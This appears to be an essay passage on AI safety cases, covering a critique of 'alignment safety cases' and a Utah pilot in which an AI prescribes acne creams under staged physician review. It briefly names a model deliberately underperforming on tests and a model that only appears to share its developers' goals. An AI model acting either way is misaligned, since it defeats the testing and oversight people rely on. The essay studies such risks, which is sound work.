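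In November 2026, OpenAI introduced its own safety cases in *Managing frontier AI risk*, which describes them as evidence-based safety arguments. The company also requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before release. These three stages are crude operating boundaries. For example, an argument that relies on a sealed research environment no longer holds once the public can use the model.

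### The critique of alignment safety cases

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, examine this type of safety case, which they call the alignment safety case. They welcome the interest in it but think it leaves out much of what makes safety cases useful in other industries.

Their main objection is that these safety cases concentrate on the decision to deploy. Aircraft engineers argue that an airplane is safe by citing decisions made throughout its design, as well as test results. Feakins and colleagues want AI developers to start the safety case before training and update it until they retire the model, so that it covers choices such as which data to leave out.

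They also find gaps in the reasoning. One published example cites test evidence as direct support for the claim that a system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack, but doesn't explain why the evidence justifies the claim. For instance, the developer would need reasons to believe that the testers were as skilled as real attackers and that the model wasn't deliberately underperforming.

AI researchers often justify using safety cases by citing the history of safety cases in nuclear power and aviation. Feakins and colleagues object that this history doesn't justify using them for AI if the AI version leaves out the methods behind it. Khlaaf and Myers West similarly criticize Google DeepMind, which planned to use a safety case to set a target for how robust its safeguards should be. In established practice, the target is set first, and the safety case then shows that the system meets it.

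The critics don't agree on every remedy. Clymer and colleagues suggested that a red team should write a "risk case" against the developer's safety case. McDermid, Jia and Habli thought this might have considerable merit. Feakins, Habli and Morgan objected that Britain's Ministry of Defence had considered and rejected risk cases, and that the inventors of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases. A regulator could still want an opponent to challenge the developer's argument, whatever the document is called.

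Feakins and colleagues sketch an alternative whose top claim is that a named system does not lead to a catastrophic impact in a stated operational context. They work through two hazardous events. In the first, the model gives out information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In the second, the model only appears to share its developers' goals. For each event, the developer has to show sufficient controls during development, at deployment and afterwards. A developer might filter the training data, train the model to refuse, check users' identities and monitor the model's output to control the first hazard.

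This structure is clearer, but Feakins and colleagues use "X%" as a placeholder for the results, so it remains a template for others to complete. One of their example operational contexts is public access through a programming interface, which allows almost any use. An engineer could enter such a context in the template and still not know which hazards to look for.

### Adding a boundary in Utah

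Utah began a pilot on October 5, 2026 that shows how an operator can supply a missing boundary. An AI from the company Nolla Health issues new prescriptions for acne without a doctor's visit, as Becker's Hospital Review reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026). The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments, which patients put on their skin. Physicians check its decisions in three stages. If they found no unacceptable prescription, the 3/n rule would give these limits on the error rate at 95% confidence:

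| Patients | What a physician does | Highest error rate consistent with a clean record |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 | Approves every prescription before it takes effect | 3% |
| Up to the 500th | Reviews decisions afterwards | 0.6% |
| After that | Checks a weekly sample | Depends on the size of the sample |

The calculation assumes that the AI and its mix of patients don't change, and that physicians recognise every bad decision.

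An operator could put the same limits around a general-purpose model, whatever model Nolla uses. Ordinary software can check whether a treatment is on the list, so this part of the boundary doesn't depend on what the model learned. The list also limits how much harm a wrong prescription can do. A 0.6% error rate may be tolerable for acne creams, but it would be far too high for drugs that can cause fatal bleeding. Developers who limit a model's capabilities also want to limit the harm it can do, and here the state does this by restricting how the model is used.

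Utah has set a different boundary for another company's AI, which renews nearly 200 common medications for chronic conditions. The list is much longer, but someone has already prescribed the drug, so the AI's decision is narrower.

Even with the acne list, a patient might have a rash that only looks like acne, and a harmless cream could then delay the right treatment. Physicians can prevent this if they see the decision beforehand, but afterwards they can only correct it. In the last stage they may never see the decision. If they sampled 20 decisions a week, they would need 25 weeks to check another 500.

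Khlaaf's skin cancer example suggests another hazard, because acne can look different on darker skin. If 5% of patients have dark skin, the first 100 patients would include about five of them, and five decisions without an error are consistent with an error rate as high as 45% in that group. After 500 patients, about 25 decisions without an error would still be consistent with a rate as high as 11%. Utah could require a minimum number of reviewed decisions for each group before loosening oversight, but the pilot would then take longer to reach its later stages.
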